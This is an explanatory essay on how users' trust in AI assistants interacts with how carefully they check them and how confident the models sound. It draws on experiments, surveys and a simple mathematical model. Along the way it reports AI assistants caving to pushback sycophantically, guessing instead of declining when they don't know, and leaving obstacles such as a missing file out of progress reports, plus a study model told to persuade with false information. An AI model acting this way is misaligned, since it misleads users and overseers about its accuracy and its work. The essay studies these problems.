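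People may look closely only after something seems odd. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* describes a study by Gu and colleagues of 22 professional analysts who verified data analyses produced by an AI. The analysts first checked what the tool had done, and when something looked off, they considered whether the results made sense. This is a sensible way to save time, but it works badly with a language model, whose mistakes often look fine. About half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

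### Trust can change while checking stays the same

The life-support experiments also test the premise more directly, because Reichenbach and colleagues measured trust and checking separately over four half-hour blocks. They expected two feedback loops, in which successes would gradually reduce checking and failures would restore it. In the group whose aid made no mistakes until the very end, trust rose over the first three blocks, but participants kept opening about 92% of the necessary readings, with no significant decline. In another group, the aid failed at the start, and trust dropped sharply and then slowly recovered. Participants in that group opened about 97% of the necessary readings throughout.

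So trust went up in both groups without a measurable fall in checking. This is only weak evidence against the premise, because the experimenters had warned everyone to cross-check every diagnosis, and the session lasted about two hours, with only about 20 faults diagnosed by the aid. Participants may also have kept clicking while paying less attention, as four of them evidently did at the end. The experiment does rule out the idea that every rise in trust quickly leads people to check less often.

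Pyae goes further and argues that checking can be a routine independent of trust, like proofreading. On this view, trust changes slowly as people learn how a chatbot fails, while habit and the ease of checking keep them verifying its answers from day to day. The main evidence is the near-zero correlation between trust and double-checking in the survey of chatbot users. One respondent said they usually trusted the chatbot's response after giving it all the necessary data, but always checked it anyway.

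When Pyae asked respondents which kinds of output they always verify, 68% named facts, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. This pattern could come from routine, but it could also be a rational way to save effort, since a false fact usually does more damage than a weak idea.

The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because answers to single questions are noisy, which makes correlations appear weaker than they are. If only 60% of the variation in the answers to each question reflected real differences between people, a true correlation of −.25 would appear as −.15, the lower end of Pyae's confidence interval. Two opposite effects could also cancel out. Trust may lead some people to check less, while people who check a lot and mostly find correct answers may come to trust the chatbot more. People may also overreport double-checking because they think they should do it.

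Even if Pyae is right, a routine does more to keep people checking often than to keep them checking thoroughly. Someone who opens every source out of habit may still read less and less of each one.

### Checking the code but not the action

How carefully people check one kind of output may also be a poor predictor of how carefully they check another. Coding agents write code, but they also ask permission for actions such as running a command or reading a file, and some of these actions leave no trace in the finished code. Wu and colleagues asked developers how they reviewed both. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers.

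The difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.42). The interval is wide, so careful reviewers could still be much less likely to approve actions this way, or somewhat more likely. But developers who inspected diffs, which show code changes line by line, less often approved four risky types of action without close review. These included destructive commands and reading passwords and other secrets.

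The survey did not measure trust. Its closest measure was how much autonomy developers gave their agents, and those who gave more also tended to approve more actions without close review. This pattern could equally reflect trust, hurry or convenience. The two measures also overlap, because letting an agent work independently is close in meaning to not reviewing what it does.

Other results are hard to explain by trust alone. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. This is the opposite of what we would expect if knowing of incidents lowered trust and so made people more careful. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that developers may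 have moved their attention from approving actions to watching the agent and interrupting it, an idea that usage records from coding tools can help to test.

Rational saving of effort doesn't fully explain the results either. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could physically hurt someone, approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. They may have safeguards that make close review less necessary, or they may be thinking of routine actions when they report approving quickly. The survey didn't ask which actions they had approved in advance, so its results can't settle this.

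### Which kind of trust matters

Part of the confusion comes from the word "trust", which can mean believing that an assistant is competent or feeling comfortable with it. *Personalized to Persuade* measured the two separately. Its 407 participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for flood barriers in an invented city. They then talked to an assistant that argued the budget was too high, and decided again. More than half of those who had first approved the budget then rejected it. Believing that the assistant was competent predicted who followed it (standardised coefficient 0.21, p = .040), while feeling comfortable with it had no significant effect.

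This suggests that a user who merely likes an assistant won't necessarily defer to it more. But the two kinds of trust shared about 60% of their variance, so the analysis could not separate them cleanly. Participants also rated their trust after deciding, and those who had just followed the assistant's advice may have called it competent to justify their choice. More importantly, the decision had no correct answer, so the experiment measured whether people relied on the assistant, not whether they checked it. Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher followed the assistant more often while trusting its competence less, so people can also rely on an assistant for reasons other than trust in its competence.

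Wu and colleagues cite a study that comes closer to the premise, in which knowledge workers with more confidence in generative AI reported thinking less critically while working with it. This is again a correlation between self-reports, but it is in the direction the loop requires.

The break-even calculation helps explain why the results differ so much. A rise in trust gives people a reason to stop checking only if their expected error rate falls below the break-even point, where checking takes as much time as it saves. If a check takes two minutes and a missed error wastes 60, someone who once expected 5% of answers to be wrong and now expects 1% should stop checking. If a missed error wasted 60 hours, checking would save time at any error rate above 1 in 1,800, so the same rise in trust should make no difference. Trust should also have little effect on checking when people's employers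 require every check or when people lack the knowledge to check anything.

Trust should therefore predict checking best when checks are optional and fairly time-consuming, and when the user's trust is a belief about how often the assistant gets this kind of task right. The legal researcher is in this position. She doesn't have to open the cases, each one takes 15 minutes, and her break-even rate of 1.25% lies between the 5% she found at first and the 1% she now assumes. People rarely work this out explicitly, so real users would probably cut back gradually rather than stop abruptly. Users who keep checking out of routine may still pay less attention during each check as their trust grows, and neither a survey about double-checking nor a count of clicks would detect that.

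## What caught and missed errors do to trust

When the legal researcher opens only one case in five, she misses most of the wrong citations. The loop's third premise has a weaker version, in which missed errors leave her trust unchanged, and a stronger version, in which they raise it because each one looks to her like another correct answer. Experiments support the weaker version well, but there is much less evidence for the stronger one, partly because people seem to trust chatbots a great deal before they have any record of the chatbots' accuracy.

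### Learned carelessness

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a model of how inattention could reinforce itself, a process called learned carelessness. A person starts with some tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it, which depends on the system's reliability and on the person's character and experience. This tendency leads them to look at the underlying data less often or less attentively, especially when they are busy or tired. They then know less about what the system is doing. Because the system is usually right, their inattention usually saves effort and does no visible harm. This strengthens the tendency, so they pay a little less attention next time.

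The model also contains a negative feedback loop. If the system fails and the person notices, their trust falls and they become more careful. Parasuraman and Manzey left the relative strength of the two loops to future research.

A missed error feeds a different loop depending on whether anyone notices its consequences. In a factory people often do, because a tank overflows or an alarm stays on. Someone who writes a memo with an invented citation may never hear of any trouble it causes, so the correcting loop is probably weaker in office work than in the control rooms that inspired the model.

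As checking declines, the correcting loop also has fewer caught errors to act on. At a 5% error rate, the legal researcher who opens every case finds one error for every 19 correct citations. When she opens one case in five, she finds one error for every 99 citations that seem fine. Each error she catches must then outweigh about five times as many apparent successes to keep her trust at the same level. If she also reads carelessly and spots only half of the errors in the cases she opens, the ratio is one to 199. The mathematical model is needed to determine how strong the correction must be to prevent runaway trust.

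### Counting unchecked answers as successes

A conscientious person can become too trusting simply by counting wrongly. If the researcher treats every citation that caused no trouble as correct, then the error rate she perceives is

true error rate × share of answers checked × share of errors that a check finds.

This is why a true error rate of 5% looked like 1% to her once she was checking only one case in five. Checking less makes the assistant seem to improve, which seems to justify checking even less.

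Counting only the citations she checked avoids this, provided she picks them at random and reads them properly. Her estimate will then be right on average however few she checks, though a smaller sample makes it noisier. If one citation in twenty is wrong and she checks two a day, there is a 36% chance that she will find no errors in two working weeks.

Most people check what looks odd rather than a random sample. Suppose that five of a hundred citations are wrong, and that ten look odd, including three of the wrong ones. A user who checks only those ten finds three errors. She would put the error rate at 30% if she judged by the checked citations alone, and at 3% if she assumed the rest were correct. Either way, she would not know about the two wrong citations that looked fine.

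Unchecked answers can be evidence of accuracy, because a partner or an opposing lawyer might have complained about a bad one. The strength of that evidence depends on how often missed errors come to light. Suppose the researcher thinks the assistant's error rate is either 1% or 5%, and a hundred unchecked citations pass without complaint. If she would have heard about every error, this silence is about 62 times as likely at the 1% rate as at the 5% rate. If she would have heard about one error in ten, it is only 1.5 times as likely, and if she would never have heard, it is no evidence either way. If she counts every unchecked answer as a success, she is in effect assuming that she would have heard about every error.

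All of this shows how trust could grow without justification, but it takes experiments to find out whether people actually reason this way.

### What a noticed error does

Lee and Moray (1992) studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant by hand or with automatic controllers. They used time series analysis to describe changes in operators' trust with what they called a "trust transfer function". Reichenbach and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that a single failure can considerably reduce trust. Lee and Moray also proposed that people choose between automatic and manual control by weighing their trust in the controller against confidence in their own ability. An operator who has lost trust in a controller might therefore still leave it on if they trust themselves even less.

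In the life-support simulation, too, failures affected trust more than successes did. When an aid that had been right about 20 times in a row made a mistake, participants lost all the trust they had gained and ended slightly below where they had started. Participants who had seen a failure at the beginning never came to trust the aid as much as the others. Only two of the 44 people who had already seen the aid fail accepted the last wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't.

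One result of the same experiment was the opposite of what learned carelessness predicts. Half of the participants received five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and the other half received 20. If carelessness grows with every success, the second group should have accepted the wrong diagnosis more often. Among people who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted it after five correct diagnoses, and three of 22 did so after 20. These numbers are too small to show that a longer record made people more careful, and two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop.

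*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examines how long damage to trust lasts. Participants saw 60 questions about invented facts, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the truth. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong, with stated confidence of 70% or more. After question 40, this group still bet only 5.3 cents on average, compared with 6.8 cents in a group without this run of errors. By then they were judging the answers almost as well as the other group (90% right compared with 92%), so they had relearned to tell when the AI was right but were still reluctant to bet on their judgments.

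A single confidently wrong answer had no significant effect on a person's bets. Three lowered them by about 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents, but seven or nine did not lower them any further. Five correct answers given with low confidence also lowered bets, though by less than five confidently wrong ones did.

The effect of confident errors may be smaller with a real assistant. Outside the run of errors, the simulated AI never gave a wrong answer with more than 55% confidence. Participants could therefore learn that answers above that level were always right, and then saw five in a row that were wrong. Confidence is a less dependable guide with real assistants, so their confident errors should be less of a shock. The bets are also an imperfect measure of trust, because people could bet that the AI was wrong. A low bet shows that someone is unsure whether they can tell its right answers from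 its wrong ones.

A caught error may or may not make people more careful about the assistant's other work. When Dhuliawala and colleagues made the AI confidently wrong about only trivia or only maths, bets fell by 0.9 cents on the affected type of question and by 0.5 cents on the other. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), found no such spillover among 24 people operating a simulated plant. Those who experienced missed alarms in training became less complacent about the alarm than those who were only told that failures might occur, but they were no more careful about the same system's diagnoses and accepted wrong ones just as often. Similarly, a lawyer who catches an invented case might start looking up every case name but still trust the assistant's summaries of what the courts held.

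The damage a noticed error does to trust also seems to depend on how serious and how recent it is. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 364 people each watched a classifier label 14 images. Some played military operators looking for security risks, and others played social media moderators protecting children. Most saw the classifier raise one serious or minor false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. The rest saw no errors. At the end, everyone rated their trust in the classifier out of 5.

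Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. In the military role, trust was about 0.85 points lower among people who saw a serious error last than among those who saw no error. Among the moderators, no such difference was significant. One of them decided after the first image that the classifier was bad, but changed their mind as it got the rest right. When Freel and colleagues excluded participants who saw no errors, severity and timing each still affected trust, but the evidence that they compounded each other was weaker (p = .08).

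Everyone rated their trust after the last image, so people who saw an early error had seen up to 13 correct answers since, while people who saw a late error had seen none. The experiment doesn't show whether people give too much weight to recent events or simply regain trust as the evidence improves. People often seem to forgive an early error, at least when the stakes are low. If so, their trust stays lower only if they keep catching errors, and someone who checks a fifth as often as before catches errors a fifth as often.

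### An assistant that is always wrong

In the betting game, people learned the truth after every answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* examined what happens when they don't. In four experiments, participants answered 30 hard two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The instructions warned them that the adviser might not always be correct.

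The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

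The first experiment, with 123 students, showed people the correct answer after each conversation. The second, with 128 students, was the same but without this feedback. In both, the last question was one the participant had been very unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Their last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the model had to talk them out of a correct belief. In the fourth, 263 adults recruited online made the decisions. They all received feedback, and their last question was one they had been confident about, rightly or wrongly. This experiment also compared the model with human advisers. The table gives the share of people who switched after talking to a model.

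| Experiment | Feedback | Model always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure of last answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure of last answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

People relied much less on a model that had misled them if they received feedback, but without it their reliance did not fall even after the model was wrong four times in a row. The small difference in the model's favour in the third experiment was not significant.

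The pattern didn't depend on the model's skill in conversation. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer. Far fewer of them switched, but a good record again mattered only with feedback. With feedback, 25% switched if the model had a good record and 6% if it didn't, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback.

Some people without feedback did notice something was wrong. In the second experiment, when the model disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they accepted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. They also estimated that the always-wrong model had made more errors. Yet they were just as easy to persuade in the last conversation. The researchers suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.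 This is a problem for the correcting loop, because a suspected error may do little to reduce reliance unless something confirms it.

Even confirmed errors had a limited effect when people knew little about the topic. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still took its advice on the last question. Some of this was chance, since people so unsure of their answers would have switched about 40% of the time anyway. In the third experiment, when people were confident and correct, only 21% switched. This fits Lee and Moray's idea that people weigh their trust in a system against their confidence in themselves, and suggests that catching errors protects users less on topics they know little about.

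### Does trust accumulate?

Reliance started high in these four experiments. The researchers had expected something similar to the story of the legal researcher, which assumes that trust starts low and builds with use. In the fourth experiment, when GPT-5 disagreed with people in their first conversation, they switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. By the last conversation, the rate for a model that had always been right was 90%, which was not a significant increase.

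That comparison probably understates the growth. The model argued for the truth in most of the first conversations but in only half of the last ones, and true answers are easier to defend. When the researchers compared conversations in which the truth was equally likely to be on the model's side, switching rose from 74% to 90% (p = .041). A different adjustment for truth gave a weaker result (p = .098). Agreement with the always-right model also rose in the first experiment, from 80% to 95% over the first four conversations. So reliance probably grows somewhat when feedback confirms that a model is right.

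The loop's stronger premise is that trust grows even without such confirmation. In the second experiment, where nobody learned whether the model was right, agreement did not change systematically from one conversation to the next. A ceiling can't fully explain this, because people with the always-wrong model accepted only about half of its early claims, which left plenty of room for agreement to rise. In the third experiment, agreement with an always-right model did rise without feedback, from 65% to 100% over four conversations. But the 100% figure came from only 18 disagreements, and agreement then fell to 38% on the harder final question. There is little sign that people count unconfirmed answers as successes, at least over five conversations.

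The experiments have important limits as a test of long collaborations. They covered five short chats in one sitting, with no reward for accuracy. The model was trying to mislead people, whereas most assistants are usually right and make honest mistakes. Participants were also told not to look anything up, so the experiments measured whether they accepted answers, not whether they checked them. Someone could accept nearly everything an assistant tells them from the first day but check every source for a month before gradually stopping.

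The results suggest a different account of how people come to trust an assistant more than it deserves. The legal researcher may have trusted the assistant a great deal from the start. While she opened every case, the errors she found kept her trust in check. Once deadlines or habit led her to open fewer, she lost most of that feedback, and her trust could return to its high starting level. On this account, missed errors matter because they don't lower her trust, even if they don't raise it.

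Many real users would be in this position from the beginning. The researchers point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they can't easily spot errors. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and a failed job application could have many causes besides a bad cover letter. Some questions, such as those about history or personal relationships, may never get a definite answer.

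The two accounts lead to different predictions about long-term use. If trust accumulates, people who have used an assistant for months without checking it should trust it more than they did in their first week. If trust only goes uncorrected, they should trust the assistant about as much as they did then, and trust should rise most among people who once checked carefully and later stopped.

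## How users' trust can raise the model's confidence

By the third month, the legal researcher's messages to her assistant treat last week's false rule as settled law. The loop's fourth premise is that messages like these make the assistant sound more confident than it otherwise would. Without this effect, her trust would not change the assistant's tone, even if its tone still affected how much she checked.

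Users' trust could raise the model's confidence in three ways. Within a conversation, the model's input includes everything the user has written, so it may build on claims the user has accepted or defer to the user's views. Outside the conversation, people may repeat the model's claims in memos and notes, which can later reach the model and look like independent evidence. And when a company trains its next model on people's ratings, raters who mark down hedged answers teach it to hedge less. The experiments on the first two routes used scripted messages or simulated people. The evidence on the third includes real people's choices, but they were rating answers for training data, and nobody tracked whether their trust in an assistant grew. The fourth premise therefore has the weakest support of the four.

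### Whether a user's tone can matter

A user's tone matters only if trusting users write differently from doubtful ones and that difference changes how sure the answers sound. Indirect evidence supports the second condition. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used people's ratings of hedged sentences to train a small model that scores how confident an answer sounds. On a set of hard factual questions, the confidence conveyed by GPT-5 mini's wording differed from its accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points. When the prompt also told the model to hedge if it was unsure, the gap fell to 34 points. For the open model Qwen3-235B it fell from 30 to 19, and for gpt-oss-120b only from 66 to 63.

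A short instruction can change how sure some models sound. But a trusting tone is a much weaker signal than an explicit request to hedge, and it might make no difference.

### Confidence after pushback

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, studied what a user's reply does to a model's calibration. They started from a standard measure called expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. They calculated it separately for each turn T of a conversation:

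ECE@T = Σ (share of turn-T answers in the group) × |accuracy of the group − average confidence of the group|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 55% are right. The gaps are 20 and 5 points, so the weighted average calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 points. A single figure for whole conversations could hide the fact that a model is well calibrated in its first answer but badly calibrated in its second.

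The researchers asked three small open models trivia and science questions. After each answer, they sent a randomly chosen prepared message that tried to persuade the model to change its answer. The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, on one set of trivia questions before and after the first such message. The last column is for MTCal, a correction the researchers propose.

| Model | Internal probability | Stated confidence | With MTCal |
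|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 → 26.4 | 22.0 → 41.7 | 5.0 → 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.1 → 33.4 | 43.6 → 58.2 | 7.7 → 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.2 → 15.5 | 26.4 → 30.9 | 8.3 → 9.2 |

Stated confidence matters most for the feedback loop because users can see it. Its calibration got worse in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set.

A larger error doesn't prove that the models became more confident. If a model swaps a right answer for a wrong one and stays just as sure, its accuracy falls and the error rises. This happened often with Llama, which changed many more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. But Llama's confidence also rose in some of these cases, which made up 24% of the conversations in which its internal confidence increased.

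Another of their comparisons suggests that the conversation inflated Llama's confidence. The researchers recalculated the model's internal confidence in its later answers using only the original question and the new answer, without the argument in between. This reduced the error in the second turn from 26 points to 8, and the error stayed below 10 points through the fifth turn. Llama was much surer of its new answer when the argument was in its context.

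The scripted user in this experiment is doubtful, not trusting, so the results are limited evidence about the loop. They do show that a user's words can make a model overconfident without adding any evidence. But if doubtful users also get overconfident answers, a user who becomes more trusting won't necessarily get more overconfident ones. The results also mean that people who check an assistant by arguing with it may talk it out of a right answer and get a wrong one stated just as confidently.

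MTCal adds a small network that computes a confidence for each answer from the language model's internal activity. Training moves that confidence toward the accuracy of all the answers given at the same turn with similar confidence. The language model itself doesn't change. A second method, ConfChat, scores each candidate for the next token by combining the model's own probability with MTCal's confidence. It then adds the scores from the first turn, so that pushback is less likely to change an answer that scored highly at the start. ConfChat raised first-turn accuracy by an average of 1.3 points and kept Llama's accuracy fairly stable as the pushback continued.

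MTCal requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer could add it to a closed model. It gives one number per answer, which isn't much help for a memo with twenty claims. It would affect users' trust only if the product displayed the number or changed the answer's wording to match.

### Messages that add no information

A second experiment is closer to ordinary work, where users usually cooperate with the assistant. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, gave four open models a series of clues to an object in one game and a city in another, and asked for a guess after each clue. Confidence should rise as the clues accumulate, and it should match accuracy at every stage.

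The researchers measured these two properties separately. For calibration, they divided each conversation into stages by the fraction completed, so that short and long conversations were comparable, and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the stages. They call this measure InfoECE. For the trend, they used Kendall's τ, which is the share of all pairs of turns in which confidence rose minus the share in which it fell. A conversation of four turns has six pairs. If confidence rises in five and falls in one, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

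The models were very poorly calibrated in the city game. They guessed correctly only 13% to 19% of the time, and their stated confidence was off by 49 to 75 points.

The most important test for the loop replaced a real clue with an empty exchange in which the user only confirmed that the hint was valid. If confidence grows simply because a conversation goes on agreeably, it should rise here too. One internal signal did rise for some models in the city game. When the researchers asked each model whether its answer was true, the probability it assigned to "true" rose by 12 points for the smaller Llama model and 15 for the larger Qwen model. It didn't rise significantly for the other two models, and in the object game it tended to fall.

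The models' stated confidence barely changed after the empty exchange, falling by an average of 0.7 points across the 16 combinations of model, game and way of asking. This is evidence against the simplest version of the premise, in which a model sounds surer the longer a friendly conversation lasts. It doesn't rule out the version in the legal researcher's story, because she also restates a false claim as a fact.

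Stated confidence also had little room to rise, since it already averaged between 69% and 91% before the empty exchange. Similarly, if a model's stated confidence is 90% on the first day of a collaboration, it can't increase much as the user's trust grows.

The researchers propose a different internal signal, P(Sufficient), which they get by asking the model whether the information so far establishes that its answer is the only correct one. A model told that the city is in Asia might guess Bogor and happen to be right, but the clue doesn't rule out Jakarta. In the city game, the larger Llama model's calibration error was 5 points with this signal, compared with 66 for its stated confidence. The signal also dropped from 14% to 3% after an empty exchange. But it wasn't always reliable, and for the larger Qwen model in the same game, it fell by 13 points even after a real clue.

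These effects would mostly end with the conversation. If the legal researcher opens a new chat every morning, yesterday's messages can affect today's answers only if the product carries them over, for example as a summary. Summarizing can itself change the model's confidence. When a summary replaced the exchange of clues in the city game, the larger Llama model's stated confidence rose from 81% to 88%, although accuracy hardly differed between the two formats. The smaller Llama model's confidence fell from 87% to 73%.

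### Claims that come back through other people

Written work lasts longer than a chat. Suppose the legal researcher puts the false rule in a memo, a colleague copies it into a client letter, and the firm stores both in a folder that the assistant can search. The next time someone asks about the rule, the assistant finds two supporting documents, both based only on its own mistake. The copies may sound more certain than the original, because people can easily drop a "probably" when they summarise.

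*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* tests whether models count such copies as new evidence. In each puzzle, the model estimates the probability that a simple claim is true, such as that a valve is open. It gets a starting probability, each observer's past record and a list of reports. The text always makes clear which reports are new measurements and which only repeat an earlier one.

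In one puzzle, the starting probability that a valve is open is 65%. Ava, who was right in eight of ten past measurements, reports that it is open. Her true reliability is unknown, so the researchers add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to her record, for a total of nine successes and three failures. Her report therefore multiplies the odds by three, from 65:35 to 195:35, or about 85%. Cleo then repeats Ava's report without measuring anything, so the probability should stay at 85%. A model that treated Cleo's report as an independent measurement of the same quality would raise it to 94%, and two more copies treated the same way would raise it to 99%.

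The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on such puzzles in two ways. In the basic method, the models learned the correct probabilities for a range of puzzles. In the other, called Latent Quotient Evidence Training, they also learned that copies should leave an estimate unchanged and that a new measurement should count the same however many copies came before it.

They then showed the models chains of eight copies, which should not have moved the odds. In the basic versions, the odds typically moved by a factor of 2.8 for Qwen and 3.0 for Phi. A factor of 2.8 would raise an estimate from 85% to 94%, but the measure ignores direction, so some of the movement may have been towards less confidence. With the extra training, the factors were only about 1.1, and the models still responded to real evidence about as well as the basic versions did.

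The closed-loop simulation adds a user whose trust depends on the model's confidence. If p is the probability the model gives, then in each round

confidence = |2p − 1|

new trust = 0.6 × old trust + 0.4 × confidence

and the simulated people send back one, two or three copies of the model's report, with more copies when trust and confidence are both high. A model that gives 85% has a confidence of 0.7. A user who starts with a trust of 0.2 moves to 0.4 and sends back one copy, while a user who starts at 0.8 moves to 0.76 and sends back two.

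After three rounds with no new evidence, the odds had moved by a factor of 3.8 in the basic version of Qwen and 3.0 in the basic version of Phi. In the versions with the extra training, the factors were 1.5 for Qwen and 1.1 for Phi.

The simulation had no condition in which trust stayed fixed, so it isn't clear how much of this came from the loop and how much from plain repetition. The chains of eight copies offer a rough comparison, because the basic versions in the simulation also received about eight copies, three as reports of their own answers and about five from simulated people. Phi's odds moved about as far as they had in the chain, and Qwen's moved somewhat further. So repetition explains most of the effect, and letting trust decide the number of copies seems to have added little over three rounds.

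The results may also exaggerate how easily copies sway ordinary models. The basic version was trained only on puzzles without copied reports, so every extra report was new evidence, and its training gave it no examples for learning to discount copies. On the other hand, the puzzles labelled every copy, while the source of a claim in a real document is often unclear. The paper also cites work by Schuster and colleagues in which repetition reversed language models' preferences between sources, so the problem isn't limited to these puzzles.

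The simulation includes no real users, and its researchers call for studies with human participants. They cite an article by Glickman and Sharot in which repeated interaction with AI amplified people's biases. That is evidence about the human half of a feedback loop, but it doesn't show whether real users repeat a model's claims back to it often enough to make the model more confident.

### Raters who mark down hedging

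Companies commonly train chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which they would choose, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* linked overconfident wording in GPT-3 and Llama 2 models to this training. The models used more hedges than emphatic phrases before preference training, and the reverse afterwards.

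The researchers then scored typical openings with a publicly available reward model. Plain ones such as "The answer is" averaged 4.0, emphatic ones 0.8 and hedged ones −1.9. Each opening stopped before the answer, so accuracy could not have affected the scores.

In the human comparisons used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 4.5% of the texts people chose and 5.0% of those they rejected. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts. Raters seem to have marked down hedging without rewarding emphasis, which would push a model towards the plain statements that users already rely on most. But the differences are small, and the hedged answers may have been worse in other ways, such as being vaguer.

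Raters who miss errors could strengthen this push. In an invented example, a model has a 70% chance of being right. Raters give a hedged answer 3.5 points out of 5 whether it is right or wrong. They give a plain answer 4 points unless they notice that it is wrong, in which case they give it 1. If they catch a share d of the errors, the plain answer earns on average

4 − 0.3 × 3 × d = 4 − 0.9d.

The plain answer's average rating is higher than the hedged answer's 3.5 whenever raters catch fewer than 56% of the errors. Training would then favour the plain answer, although it is wrong three times in ten. If a company trained the model on ratings from users who had stopped checking its answers, each error they missed would favour confident wording. Users' trust could raise the model's confidence in this way even if their tone had no effect.

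Preference training may also strengthen the first route by making models sycophantic, meaning that they tend to cater to the user's opinions. Zhang, Li and colleagues link this tendency to how readily models abandon correct answers under pressure. A sycophantic model that gives in when a user disputes a true claim would presumably also go along when a user repeats a false one.

### Guessing and leaving out obstacles

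Tests can push models in the same direction as raters. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by admitting that it doesn't know. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge whose main score penalises wrong answers but not declining to answer. In the company's overall index, as described in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), accuracy on this test counts for 10% and avoiding wrong guesses for 5%.

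Knowing more doesn't by itself stop a model from guessing. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that at maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%. Yet only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the test's questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra.

These rates leave out the questions a model gets right, so they overstate how often its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 40 and declines the rest, so about 24 of its answers, or 28%, are wrong. The second guesses wrongly on 10% of the 40 and declines the rest, so four of its answers, or about 6%, are wrong. A low rate also isn't enough to make a model useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates Artificial Analysis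 has listed, 1%, but it could achieve that by declining nearly everything it doesn't know. The rates also don't measure how sure the guesses sounded.

An assistant can also sound too sure because of what it leaves out. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one coding test because it was more likely to omit key facts.

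A progress report that doesn't mention the missing file contains no overconfident phrase but still implies that the work is done, so counting hedges would not reveal the problem. These results don't show what caused the omissions, and there is no sign that users' trust contributed.

Changes from training also reach every user at once, whether or not they trust the assistant. The legal researcher's assistant might stop mentioning problems in her third month because its developer replaced the model while her trust happened to be high. To find out whether her trust was responsible, someone would have to give the same model her actual messages and a more doubtful version with the same facts, then compare how often it hedged.

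## The loop as a mathematical model

The errors the legal researcher still catches may or may not be enough to keep her trust low, depending on how strong each link in the loop is. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers.

### One equation for the loop

Let T be the user's trust, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The assistant's error rate is e, and a check finds an error with probability d. Expressed confidence, c, also runs from 0 to 1, and b is how strongly it discourages checking. The user checks each answer with probability

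(1 − bc)(1 − T).

A user with a trust of 0.6 checks 40% of answers if the assistant's tone makes no difference (bc = 0), and 20% if bc = 0.5. The model has confidence affect checking directly rather than through trust, because the experiments on wording found little effect on trust.

The user notices an error only if the answer is wrong, she checks it and the check works. The probability of all three is

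p = ed(1 − bc)(1 − T).

After an answer with no noticed error, trust moves a small fraction of the way towards 1. After a noticed error, it moves k times that fraction of the way towards 0. The average change in trust per answer is therefore proportional to

(1 − p)(1 − T) − kpT.

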